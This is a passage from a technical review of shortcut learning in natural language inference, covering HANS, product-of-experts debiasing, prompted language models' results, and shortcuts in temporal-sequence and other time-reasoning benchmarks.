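Adding about 400 examples, or 0.1% of the training set, was enough for the model to handle the swaps correctly. The examples also helped with relative clauses, which they weren't designed to teach. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the model must have learned something from the grammar of the swapped sentences. The second explanation looks right for these constructions.

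On passives, by contrast, BERT averaged 40% over the two labels with 1,215 added pairs, which is worse than guessing. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may actually lack the knowledge it needs here. Alternatively, the swaps may have partly taught it to answer "entailment" when the nouns keep their order and "non-entailment" when they don't. That rule works for swaps but fails on passives. It cannot fully explain the results, because it would get every entailed passive wrong and BERT got 67% of them right.

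### Training against a known shortcut

In 2019 three groups independently proposed a way to reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut without adding examples. They are Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. The method, called product of experts, uses two models. A simple one sees only features of the shortcut, such as whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The main model sees the whole pair. During training, the method multiplies their probabilities for each label k and rescales the results to add up to 1:

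p̂(k) = p(k) b(k) / Σⱼ p(j) b(j),

where p comes from the main model and b from the shortcut model. Training adjusts the main model to make the combined prediction p̂ correct. For testing, the researchers discard the shortcut model and use the main model alone.

Suppose every word of a hypothesis occurs in its premise. The shortcut model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. Early in training, the main model gives entailment 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.360, 0.015 and 0.015, so the combined probability of entailment is 0.360 / 0.390 = 0.92.

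If the correct label is entailment, training raises the main model's score for entailment in proportion to 1 minus the predicted probability of entailment. Otherwise, it lowers that score in proportion to the predicted probability of entailment.

| Correct label | Push on the entailment score, ordinary training | Push with product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | +0.60 | +0.08 |
| Neutral or contradiction | −0.40 | −0.92 |

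MNLI has 2,158 fully overlapping pairs of the first kind and 261 of the second. If all of them had these probabilities, the pushes in ordinary training would total about +1,190, and the model would learn to link overlap with entailment. With product of experts, they would total about −75. The pushes would balance once the main model gave entailment a probability of about 0.31, which is close to one in three, so overlap alone would no longer favor any label.

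He and colleagues work out the two extreme cases. If the shortcut model gives the right label a probability of 1, the main model learns nothing from the example. If the shortcut model gives every label the same probability, the example has the same effect as in ordinary training.

A simpler method keeps ordinary training but gives less weight to examples that the shortcut model gets right. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' debiased focal loss multiplies the usual loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, by (1 − b(y))^γ, where y is the correct label. With γ = 2, the entailed pair above would get a weight of 0.01 and a neutral one about 0.90. The reweighting method of Clark and colleagues is the case γ = 1. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) instead uses confidence regularization, which trains a new model to imitate an ordinary one whose predictions have been made less confident on examples that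 the shortcut solves.

All of these methods require researchers to know the shortcut in advance, but others try to avoid this. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses product of experts with a weak general model in place of the shortcut model, on the assumption that a weak model will mostly learn shortcuts. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI and then again on only the "forgettable" examples, which a simple model either never learned or learned and later got wrong. When the simple model was a word-matching model, there were 63,390 such examples. A second round on the same number of random examples gave only 63.6% on HANS, so the improvement came from the choice of examples.

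| BERT training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: ordinary | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues: ordinary | 84.5% | 61.9% |
| Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3% |
| Debiased focal loss | 84.0% | 69.3% |
| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues: ordinary | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Second round on forgettable examples | 83.1% | 70.5% |

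The improvements of four to eight points are real but modest. Each method has to be compared with the ordinary BERT from the same study, because baselines differ between studies. The 100 runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen averaged 57% on HANS, about five points below the ordinary models in the table. Comparing a new method with that average would therefore overstate its improvement by about five points.

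HANS also has no separate development set, so some researchers chose their settings based on HANS scores. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried five values of γ and kept the one that scored best on HANS, their score rose from 69.3% to 72.0%. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) also selects models on HANS, citing earlier work that did the same. Scores obtained this way overstate how well a method would handle a shortcut that has no test yet.

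### Better inference or a new shortcut

The detailed results of Clark and colleagues, averaged over eight runs, show what lies behind the higher totals:

| BERT training | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 100% | 99% | 49% | 8% | 22% |
| Reweighting | 68% | 84% | 81% | 77% | 45% | 60% |
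| Product of experts | 54% | 69% | 71% | 81% | 63% | 69% |

On overlap pairs, reweighting gained 28 points on the non-entailment label and lost 28 on the entailment label. Product of experts lost more than it gained, lowering the average from 73% to 68%. Both methods made BERT answer "entailment" less often on these pairs, but neither made it better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. Results on subsequence and constituent pairs improved overall, with product of experts raising the averages from 54% to 66% and from 61% to 70%, respectively.

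Min and colleagues list results for an early version of Karimi Mahabadi's product of experts, which scored 94% on entailed overlap pairs and 62% on non-entailed ones, but only 19% on non-entailed subsequence pairs. Its overall HANS score was 67%, almost the same as that of Clark and colleagues' version, though the two models made very different errors.

Product of experts can teach a model the reverse of a shortcut. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding a number to MNLI hypotheses that usually matched the label, along with a marker that indicated when the number was unreliable. They then tested with random numbers, so a model that ignored the number would give the matching label a probability of about 33%. When the marker indicated an unreliable number, the model trained with product of experts gave that label 22.5%. It had learned during training to cancel out the shortcut model's mistakes,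 and it kept doing so after that model was removed. A variant that learns how much to rely on the shortcut model for each example avoided the problem, giving the label 34.5%. On HANS, this variant kept BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs almost unchanged, but its overall accuracy was only 64.0%.

Whether these methods help depends on what the model could already do. Clark and colleagues also applied product of experts to a recurrent model without BERT's pretraining. Its accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 1% to 18%, but its accuracy on entailed ones fell from 98% to 78%, so the average fell slightly. This fits Min and colleagues' explanation. Discouraging a shortcut can lead a model to use grammatical knowledge it already has, but it doesn't supply that knowledge.

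The repairs are also specific to the shortcut they target. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT not to rely on clues in the hypothesis alone, its HANS score did not improve (60.4%, compared with 61.9% for ordinary training). When they trained it not to rely on word overlap, it gained at most 0.4 points on MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Training against both shortcuts at once improved both results. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, uses a hypothesis-only model as its shortcut model, so its method is unlikely to repair failures on HANS.

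He et al. got a large improvement on HANS from a hypothesis-only shortcut model, which seems to conflict with this. But they trained that version of BERT for eight passes through the data and the ordinary version for only four, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

If debiasing improves inference in general, it should also help on other datasets. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on ten datasets that do not share SNLI's known clues. Their two methods improved accuracy on all ten, by between 0.2 and 3.8 points. They tuned the debiasing strength for each dataset using some of its labelled examples, so these small gains may be somewhat overstated.

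In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained a simple classifier to tell, from BERT's internal representation of a pair, whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Debiasing made this easier, though it should have become harder if the models had learned to ignore overlap. The classifier was right 89% of the time with ordinary BERT and between 91% and 94% of the time with eight debiased versions, even though those versions did better on non-entailed overlap pairs. Tests for nine other properties of the sentences, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, showed little change, so there was no sign that the debiased models represented grammar much better.

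This result does not prove that the debiased models use a new shortcut, because a model may need to detect overlap to avoid relying on it. The result would be the same whether a model had learned to treat high overlap as evidence against entailment or to check the grammar whenever overlap is high. A model that checked the grammar would keep its accuracy on entailed pairs, but most of the debiased models in Clark and colleagues' experiments did not.

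## How prompted language models do on HANS

Researchers could look in MNLI for the cause of BERT's failures on HANS, but a prompted model has no single known training set to examine. It may have picked up a shortcut from web text, instruction tuning or the examples in the prompt, and developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Some researchers ask for one of the three NLI labels, while others ask whether the hypothesis is "definitely true". This choice could change a model's answers on pairs with reported speech, which HANS labels more strictly than MNLI does. A prompted model's HANS score is therefore specific to the prompt used.

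### GPT-3 with examples from MNLI

*Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) tested code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI also trained on program code. The prompt contained 16 solved examples drawn at random from MNLI. The paper compared the model with large versions of BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.2% | 71.4% | 14.8 |
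| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 77.1% | 12.0 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 77.6% | 75.3% | 2.3 |

Si and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's small difference of 2.3 points between MNLI and HANS that prompting is more robust than fine-tuning. But RoBERTa beat GPT-3 on both tests, and GPT-3's difference is small largely because it did badly on MNLI. The raw scores also aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS. As a share of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, GPT-3 drops from 66% on MNLI to 51% on HANS, RoBERTa from 84% to 54%, and BERT from 79% to 43%. GPT-3 still drops the least, but by much more than 2.3 points.

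The results for the six cells show where it went wrong:

| GPT-3 on HANS | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 87.9% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Non-entailed | 96.9% | 53.7% | 42.2% |

GPT-3 handled the overlap pairs well, including those where the hypothesis swaps the subject and object of the first sentence. On non-entailed constituent pairs, such as "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor slept", it was wrong more often than right.

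Si and colleagues suspect that the remaining shortcuts come from pretraining, and MNLI's statistics support this. Only 2,419 of its 392,702 training pairs have a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise, so 16 random examples have about a 9% chance of including at least one. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned the full-overlap shortcut from the prompt, although pairs with partial overlap might have contributed.

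A related experiment in the same paper suggests that adding prompt examples can lower accuracy. GPT-3 had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. It was also tested on PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. With four examples from an ordinary set of question pairs, GPT-3 scored 78.2% on that set and 80.5% on PAWS. With 16 examples, it scored 83.5% on the ordinary set but 73.7% on PAWS. The additional examples may have led GPT-3 to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning, though the choice of examples could also have affected the scores.

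### Ten models, with and without written steps

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, tested ten models on 600 HANS pairs, 100 for each of the six cells, with eight solved MNLI examples in the prompt. Each question gave the premise and then asked "Is it definitely true that", followed by the hypothesis. In a second version of the prompt, the examples included a chain of thought that named the subject, verb and object of each sentence before the answer.

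In the table, the number before each arrow is the accuracy without written steps, and the number after it is the accuracy with them.

| Model | Entailed, all | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 → 99% | 86 → 0% | 76 → 0% | 85 → 6% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 → 97% | 99 → 94% | 70 → 48% | 74 → 35% |
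| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 → 97% | 98 → 84% | 86 → 48% | 88 → 38% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97 → 100% | 99 → 99% | 50 → 34% | 61 → 11% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 → 8% | 82 → 5% | 27 → 11% | 9 → 12% |
| GPT-4 | 97 → 97% | 94 → 92% | 48 → 46% | 49 → 35% |
| PaLM | 98 → 99% | 97 → 94% | 57 → 57% | 27 → 13% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 → 100% | 78 → 96% | 36 → 41% | 3 → 2% |
| Llama 2 | 94 → 98% | 99 → 91% | 78 → 51% | 27 → 11% |
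| CodeLlama | 89 → 68% | 96 → 100% | 56 → 89% | 55 → 47% |

Without writing out reasoning steps, every model got at least 78% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right. Fine-tuned BERT averaged 9.5% on such pairs in *UNMASK* (2026). The prompted models did worse on pairs that test the narrower heuristics. Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM further trained on instructions, wrongly labeled 97 of the 100 non-entailed constituent pairs as entailed.

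Models with similar overall accuracy can make opposite errors. Text-davinci-001 and Flan-PaLM both got about 69% of all pairs right, but text-davinci-001 rejected too many hypotheses and Flan-PaLM accepted too many. Scores also did not follow model size or age. GPT-4 averaged about 81% over the two labels, below the 87% of the older code-davinci-002. Models trained on a lot of code did better on two other grammar tasks in the paper, but had no consistent advantage on HANS.

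Si and colleagues also tested code-davinci-002. It scored 53.7% and 42.2% on non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs in their experiment, but 70% and 74% in this one. With only 100 pairs per cell, chance could account for about ten points of the difference. The rest probably comes from the prompts, which differed in their wording and in the number and choice of examples.

Writing out steps lowered the overall accuracy of nine of the ten models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below 10% on both labels when it wrote out steps, which a preference for one answer cannot explain. Most of its responses probably did not contain an answer in the expected form. Most of the other models that got worse accepted the hypothesis more often.

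The content of the steps may explain this. Naming subjects and objects is useful when the hypothesis rearranges the premise, and most models stayed above 90% on overlap pairs. It is much less useful when the premise is "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and the hypothesis is "The actor slept". The actor is the subject of "slept" in both sentences, so the steps make them look alike and can leave out the word "if", which decides the answer. Some steps were also wrong. In one example from Mueller and colleagues, the steps wrongly give the actor as the subject of "The lawyer advised the actor".

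The models in these tests imitated one style of written reasoning that the researchers designed. The results do not show how well a model does when it has learned in training to choose its own steps.

### False correlations planted in the prompt

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested in *DecodingTrust* whether prompt examples can teach a shortcut. They chose six constructions from HANS, such as passives, relative clauses and clauses after verbs like "knew" or "believed". For each one, they wrote prompts with 16 solved examples. Eight contained the construction and all had the same label, while the other eight came from SNLI and had the opposite label. Every label was correct, but a model could learn the false rule that the construction determines the label.

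The researchers then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 2,000 HANS pairs with the same construction, half of them entailed. They repeated this with five random draws of examples. The results for clauses after verbs were the most striking:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-3.5: gap between labels | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: gap between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 59% | 81 points | 58% | 84 points |
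| Construction always entailed | 56% | 86 points | 67% | 66 points |
| Construction never entailed | 78% | 30 points | 51% | 98 points |

Given eight non-entailed examples, GPT-4 correctly labeled nearly all non-entailed pairs but only about 2% of entailed ones. It had almost certainly learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever a pair used the same construction as the examples. The same examples helped GPT-3.5, probably because they counteracted its existing tendency to answer "entailment".

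The paper reports the size of the gap between the two labels but not which label did better, so the direction of each model's initial bias is partly guesswork. GPT-4's gap shrank with entailed examples and grew with non-entailed ones, which suggests that, unlike GPT-3.5, it was biased towards "non-entailment" on these pairs from the start.

The planted correlation did not always lower accuracy. With non-entailed examples, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95% to 100% on subsequence pairs with relative clauses, and from 96% to 100% on pairs with prepositional phrases. The model apparently learned how these sentences work instead of linking them to a label. Wang and colleagues concluded that false correlations mislead GPT-3.5 more easily than GPT-4. This is true for most of the constructions, but GPT-4's 98-point gap is the largest in the experiment.

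### Models of 2025 and 2026

The most recent HANS results for large prompted models come from Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*. They tested three models with publicly available weights, first without examples and then with three examples from MNLI:

| Model | MNLI, no examples | HANS, no examples | MNLI, three examples | HANS, three examples |
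|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 76.2% | 88.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6% | 73.7% | 84.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 65.5% | 75.9% | 69.9% |

Four methods for correcting a model's preferences raised these HANS scores by at most two points. All the models answered without a long chain of thought. The paper does not split the HANS results by label, so a score of 76% could come from a strong preference for "entailment" or from errors spread evenly over both labels.

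*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a paper on training with little data, reports that a version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.6% on HANS. It got 98.9% of entailed pairs right but only 42.3% of non-entailed ones, which makes it more likely that the preference is real, at least for that model.

Very small models still do little better than guessing. Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% with examples in the prompt, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). A 50% boost to parts of the network that help it process certain grammatical structures raised the score to 54.9%.

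In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each HANS hypothesis logically follows from its premise. It scored 82%, and adding five examples to the prompt made no difference. The score rose to 87% when they added a graph of each sentence's meaning, which shows who did what to whom. This was mainly because GPT-4o rejected more hypotheses, answering "no" 1,759 more times, rather than because it reasoned better.

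Switching answers to "no" at random would not have raised accuracy, so the model must have switched mostly on pairs where "no" was correct. But it may simply have been least sure of "yes" on those pairs. On MNLI, the same graphs lowered its accuracy from 91% to 75%. Min, Yang and Wein conclude that the graphs exaggerate superficial differences between sentences, which happens to help on HANS.

The leading closed models of 2026 appear to have no published HANS scores. The nearest evidence is for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Sun and colleagues gave it 3,000 MNLI pairs, split equally among the three labels, whose sentences shared more than 80% of their words. It answered "entailment" for 43.1% of these pairs, when the correct share was 33.3%. For pairs that shared less than 20% of their words, the figure was 31.6%.

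GPT-5.1 was still biased towards answering "entailment" when the premise and hypothesis shared words, though far less than the first classifiers tested on HANS. Some of this bias may come from the labels rather than a shortcut, because people often disagree about whether an MNLI pair is entailed or neutral.

### Several biases in one example

Sun and colleagues argue that recent models resist single shortcuts fairly well but fail when several point to the same wrong answer. Their benchmark, MB-Ben, combines five features that made GPT-5.1 favor "entailment":

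- The hypothesis is more than five words shorter than the premise.
- The two sentences share more than 80% of their words.
- An automatic measure rates their meanings as very similar.
- One of them contains a speculative word, such as "might".
- The hypothesis says "he" about someone in an occupation held mostly by men.

In one example, the premise describes Alex, a constable who patrols the entire city to document its architecture and roads. The hypothesis is that he probably patrols the entire city to document its architecture. The correct label is neutral because the premise does not give Alex's gender.

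The researchers generated 6,000 such pairs from templates, split equally among the labels. Three of the researchers checked the 200 pairs of verb phrases that fill the templates. They also made a second set of 6,000 pairs, each with three of the five features chosen at random. Guessing would score 33% on either set.

| Model | Three features | Three features, with thinking | Five features | Five features, with thinking |
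|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

"Thinking" means the model wrote out a long chain of thought before answering. This helped GPT-5.1 a great deal with three features but hardly at all with five. Qwen3's improvement with three features is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists 68.6% for the same model without thinking.

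The low scores with five features may come from how models read the pronoun in the neutral pairs, which would be a simpler cause than the number of biases. These pairs use verb phrases that would otherwise make the hypothesis true, so only the pronoun makes them neutral. A reader who takes "he" to mean Alex will answer "entailment" on all of them and can score at most 67%. Every result with five features is below that limit.

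It is also debatable whether this reading is a mistake. If both sentences describe the same scene, as in SNLI, "he" most naturally refers to Alex. GPT-5.1 almost always read such pairs this way. In a separate test with only one of the five features, occupation, a third of the pairs were neutral. GPT-5.1 answered "neutral" only 6.3% of the time, so it must have got at least 27% of the pairs wrong.

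All the five-feature pairs contain the pronoun, but only about 60% of the three-feature pairs would contain it if the features were drawn evenly. That difference could explain much of the drop in scores, but it cannot explain everything, because the models also made more errors on contradictions than on entailed pairs. To separate the explanations, researchers would need neutral pairs that do not depend on anyone's gender.

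### What a high score could mean after 2019

HANS and the program that generates it have been public since 2019, so a model trained on web text may have seen both. It could have memorized pairs with their labels. It could also have learned the templates, and BERT got perfect scores after training on other pairs from those templates. The many papers that explain HANS could also help a model, since they list its constructions and give the correct answers.

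Researchers have little direct evidence of such exposure. Mueller and colleagues asked GPT models whether they had seen the data for the paper's grammar tasks, and the models did not say they had. Google's chatbot Bard, which was not part of the experiment, answered that it had seen tests like HANS. Both answers are weak evidence, because a chatbot can easily make up facts about its own training.

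In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues searched the training data of two models they had built themselves. They found almost no runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in HANS. This is better evidence, but it applies only to their data. The method may also miss some copies, since a sentence like "The professor recognized the secretaries" has only five words.

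Exposure makes high scores harder to interpret than low ones. It could explain why a model gets 95% of non-entailed constituent pairs right, but it is unlikely to explain why GPT-4 gets only 49%.

New templates would help to tell these explanations apart. Changing the nouns and verbs in the old templates would detect a model that had memorized particular pairs, but not one that had learned the templates. To detect the latter, researchers need new constructions on which the same heuristics fail. They could also reverse patterns that give away the label in HANS. For example, a HANS hypothesis that begins with a bare plural is always entailed. A new template could pair "Students of professors mentioned the lawyer" with "Professors mentioned the lawyer", which also begins with a bare plural but is not entailed.

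The researchers would have to keep the new pairs private until they had tested the models, and then compare the results with those on the original HANS. If a model did equally well on both, memorization would be an unlikely explanation for its original score. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the new sentences might be more difficult, which the researchers could check by testing people on both sets.

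## Temporal-sequence puzzles and other tests of reasoning about time

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS so that word matching fails on half of its pairs, but the temporal-sequences task in BIG-bench has no such safeguard. Each item describes when a person woke up, where and between what times other people saw them that day, and when a certain place closed. The model has to choose which of four intervals is the one when the person could have gone to that place.

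### Subtracting the sightings from the day

Here is a new example. Nora woke up at 9am. Omar saw her at the market from 10am to 12pm, Priya saw her in the library from 12pm to 3pm, and Sam saw her in the park from 3pm to 5pm. The bookshop closed at 5pm. When could Nora have gone to the bookshop?

The intended method is interval subtraction. The visit must fall between the time she woke up, w, and the closing time, c, but outside every sighting, each of which runs from some time s to some time e:

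free time = [w, c] − ([s₁, e₁] ∪ [s₂, e₂] ∪ … ∪ [sₙ, eₙ]).

Nora's day runs from 9am to 5pm. Removing her time at the market leaves 9am to 10am and 12pm to 5pm. Removing the library leaves 9am to 10am and 3pm to 5pm, and removing the park leaves only 9am to 10am. The puzzles ignore travel time, so Nora can leave the market at noon and arrive at the library at the same moment.

### Crossing out what the story repeats

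Paranjape, Lundberg and colleagues (2023), in *ART*, a paper on getting language models to solve problems in steps, reprint an item about Tiffany, who went to a swimming pool. She woke up at 6am, four people saw her during the day, and the pool closed after 8pm. The item has these options:

| Option | Where the same interval appears in the story |
|---|---|
| 12pm to 5pm | Tiffany was attending class |
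| 6pm to 8pm | Tiffany was reading at the library |
| 10am to 12pm | Nowhere |
| 6am to 10am | Tiffany was waiting at the airport |

The right answer is 10am to 12pm. A reader can find it by crossing out every option that also appears in the story, without knowing that 10am comes before 12pm or even that these are times.

The same rule solves an item in *Orca* (2023), where Michael went to a football field, and one in *Auto-Instruct* (2023), where Jason went to the movies. In both, the three wrong options repeat the times of sightings. The right answer can never do this, because it is a time when nobody saw the person, so the rule can fail only if a wrong option also matches no sighting.

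Three items are a small sample. Even if a fifth of all items had a wrong option that the story did not repeat, a sample of three would include none of them about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). But the items have the same wording apart from names, places and times, so a program probably generated them all and chose the wrong options in the same way.

Removing the options would stop this shortcut. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) used the task without options in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* to study when a model should decline to answer. Because the model could phrase its answer freely, a script could no longer mark it, so they asked a language model to rate each response's similarity to the right answer from 1 to 10 and counted ratings above a threshold as correct.

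Even without options, picking the two times that occur only once gives the free interval, and this is simpler than subtraction. In Tiffany's story, 6am, 5pm, 6pm and 8pm each occur twice, because one sighting starts when she wakes up, another ends when the pool closes, and others start when the previous one ends. Only 10am and 12pm occur once, and she is free between them. In Nora's story, the two times are 9am and 10am. The rule works whenever the sightings fill the day without overlapping and leave a single gap.

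To make both rules fail, a test designer would have to change the options and the sightings. Suppose Omar saw Nora at the market from 10am to 1pm and Priya saw her there from 12pm to 3pm, with the rest of the story unchanged. The options could be 9am to 10am, 9am to 12pm, 12pm to 1pm, and 5pm to 7pm. None repeats a sighting, and three use only times that occur once, but subtracting the sightings still leaves 9am to 10am.

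| Version of Nora's puzzle | Cross out repeated intervals | Pick the two times that occur once | Subtract intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong options repeat sightings | Right | Right | Right |
| Wrong options are new intervals | Has to guess | Right | Right |
| No options | Gives no answer | Right | Right |
| New intervals, overlapping sightings | Has to guess | Leaves three candidates | Right |

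A test may contain a shortcut that models do not use. A version of GPT-3 got Tiffany's item wrong. It copied out the clues, then ruled out 10am to 12pm on the irrelevant ground that she was at the library from 6pm to 8pm, and chose 12pm to 5pm, when she was in class. A low score on this task is therefore informative, since the model failed even with shortcuts available, but a high score is much weaker evidence about whether a model can subtract intervals.

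Written steps do not settle whether a model is reasoning about time either. Paranjape and colleagues corrected the model's solution by adding a question about each option, such as whether Tiffany is free from 12pm to 5pm. Each "no" cites a sighting with exactly that interval, and the "yes" is given because there is no such sighting. This is a sensible way to solve the item, but it applies the same crossing-out rule. The corrected steps also include an opening time for the pool that is not in the story. The explanation in *Orca* likewise relies on a closing time that is missing from the question as printed there. Without it, Michael could also have gone after 8pm, but no option allows for this, so the omission does not affect the answer.

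BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces the temporal-sequence puzzle with a harder one about several people's calendars. Other researchers have tested abilities that the original puzzle hardly requires.

### What "temporal reasoning" covers

Researchers use "temporal reasoning" for several kinds of problem. Three of the examples below come from a benchmark called Test of Time.

| Kind | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
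| Order | Anna was mayor until 2010, and Ben from 2010 to 2014. Who came first? | Anna |
| Duration | Stella was born on 16 December 1999 and William on 3 October 2000. How old is Stella, in days, when William is 400 days old? | 692 |
| Date arithmetic | A licence expires on 18 May 2017 and its holder can renew it 117 days in advance. What is the earliest renewal date? | 21 January 2017 |
| Overlap | Lucas is free from 11 to 12 and from 3:30 to 5, Asher from 11 to 12:30 and from 4 to 5. How many half-hour meetings could start on the hour or half hour? | 4 |
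| Typical times | Do people usually eat breakfast at 8am or 8pm? | 8am |

The temporal-sequence puzzle requires little reasoning specific to time. There are no dates to add or durations to calculate, and knowledge of everyday habits doesn't help. The solution would be the same if the clock times were centimetre marks on a ruler and the task were to find the uncovered stretch.

The puzzle also leaves out most of the ways two events can be related in time. Allen's interval algebra (1983) lists 13. One event can come before another, meet it (end exactly when the other starts), overlap it, start it, happen during it or finish it. Each of these six has a converse, such as "after" for "before", and in the thirteenth relation both events cover the same interval. In the puzzle, one sighting either meets the next or comes before it with a gap.

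*ChronoSense* (Islakoglu and Kalo, 2025) tested each temporal relation separately with true-or-false questions about two events. GPT-4o answered about 95% of the "before" and "after" questions correctly but did worse on finer relations. Islakoglu and Kalo also suspect that models answer some questions about time from memory.

Partial overlap is a problem for more recent models too. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026) wrote 360 stories that mostly give times relative to other events, such as "two days after the interview", rather than as dates. They asked five models to fill in a table of the relations between every pair of events in each story. They scored each relation by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the real cases and makes few false claims. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 0.65 on "before" and about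 0.4 on "during" and its converse. No model scored above 0.07 on partial overlap in either direction. The models made the most errors on flashbacks, where the story mentions the later event first.

The same experiment shows how much the scoring can matter. DeepSeek was right on only 45% of the pairs that counted towards the score, while always answering "before" would have been right on about 61%. But much of this apparent failure to reason about time came from miscounting columns. Many of DeepSeek's rows had one symbol too many or too few, and the original scoring discarded those rows entirely. Under a more lenient way of reading the tables, DeepSeek scored about the same as always answering "before". On the pairs it had answered in well-formed rows, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "before".

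### Test of Time

Many earlier questions about time concern well-known people and events, so a model may remember the answers. *Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a list of Chelsea's head coaches and their dates. Gemini Advanced correctly answered that Frank Lampard's second spell came right before Mauricio Pochettino. When the researchers replaced the coaches' names with codes such as E5, the model named the wrong person. It had picked the line directly below Pochettino's, while Lampard's two spells share a line further down the list. This is a single example, but it shows how knowing the answer can hide a failure to use the dates.

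To prevent this, the researchers built a set of 2,800 questions about invented facts. A program draws a random network of 5 to 30 entities, gives the entities and their relations meaningless codes, assigns dates to each relation, and writes facts such as "E11 was the R21 of E23 from 1983 to 1985." The set has ten questions for each combination of seven kinds of network, eight kinds of question and five ways of ordering the facts. They call this part semantic, meaning that it tests the logic of time.

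They tested five models in the summer of 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the differences between conditions are now more useful than the scores.

| Kind of network | Average number of facts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from Wikidata, names removed | 25 | 86% |
| Star | 34 | 75% |
| Scale-free | 53 | 75% |
| Barabási–Albert | 144 | 62% |
| Erdős–Rényi | 316 | 51% |
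| Stochastic block | 368 | 52% |
| Complete (every pair linked) | 620 | 42% |

Fatemi and colleagues conclude that both the number of facts and the shape of the network matter. The evidence for shape is weak, because accuracy falls almost steadily as the number of facts rises. They point out that models did better on stochastic block networks than on Erdős–Rényi ones, even though the stochastic block networks had more facts, but the difference is only about one percentage point. GPT-4o also did four points better on scale-free networks than on stars. With 400 questions per kind of network, either difference could be due to chance.

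The type of question made a large difference as well:

| What the model has to find | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| When a relation started or ended | 92% |
| How long it lasted | 74% |
| Which entity had it first | 67% |
| Which entity had it when another relation started | 64% |
| Which entity had it in a given year | 64% |
| Which entity had it immediately before or after another | 56% |
| How many entities had it between two years | 54% |
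| All entities that had it, in order | 32% |

Models did no better at finding who held a relation in a given year, which takes only one fact, than on some questions that require several. This doesn't fit well with Fatemi and colleagues' explanation of the results, that questions requiring one fact are easier. The contrast with the first row is more revealing. When the question is when a relation started, the model only has to copy the answer from the text. When the question is who held the relation in 1932, the model has to recognize that 1932 falls between, say, 1930 and 1935, even though "1932" may not appear in the facts. String matching lets a model skip this same step in the temporal-sequence puzzle.

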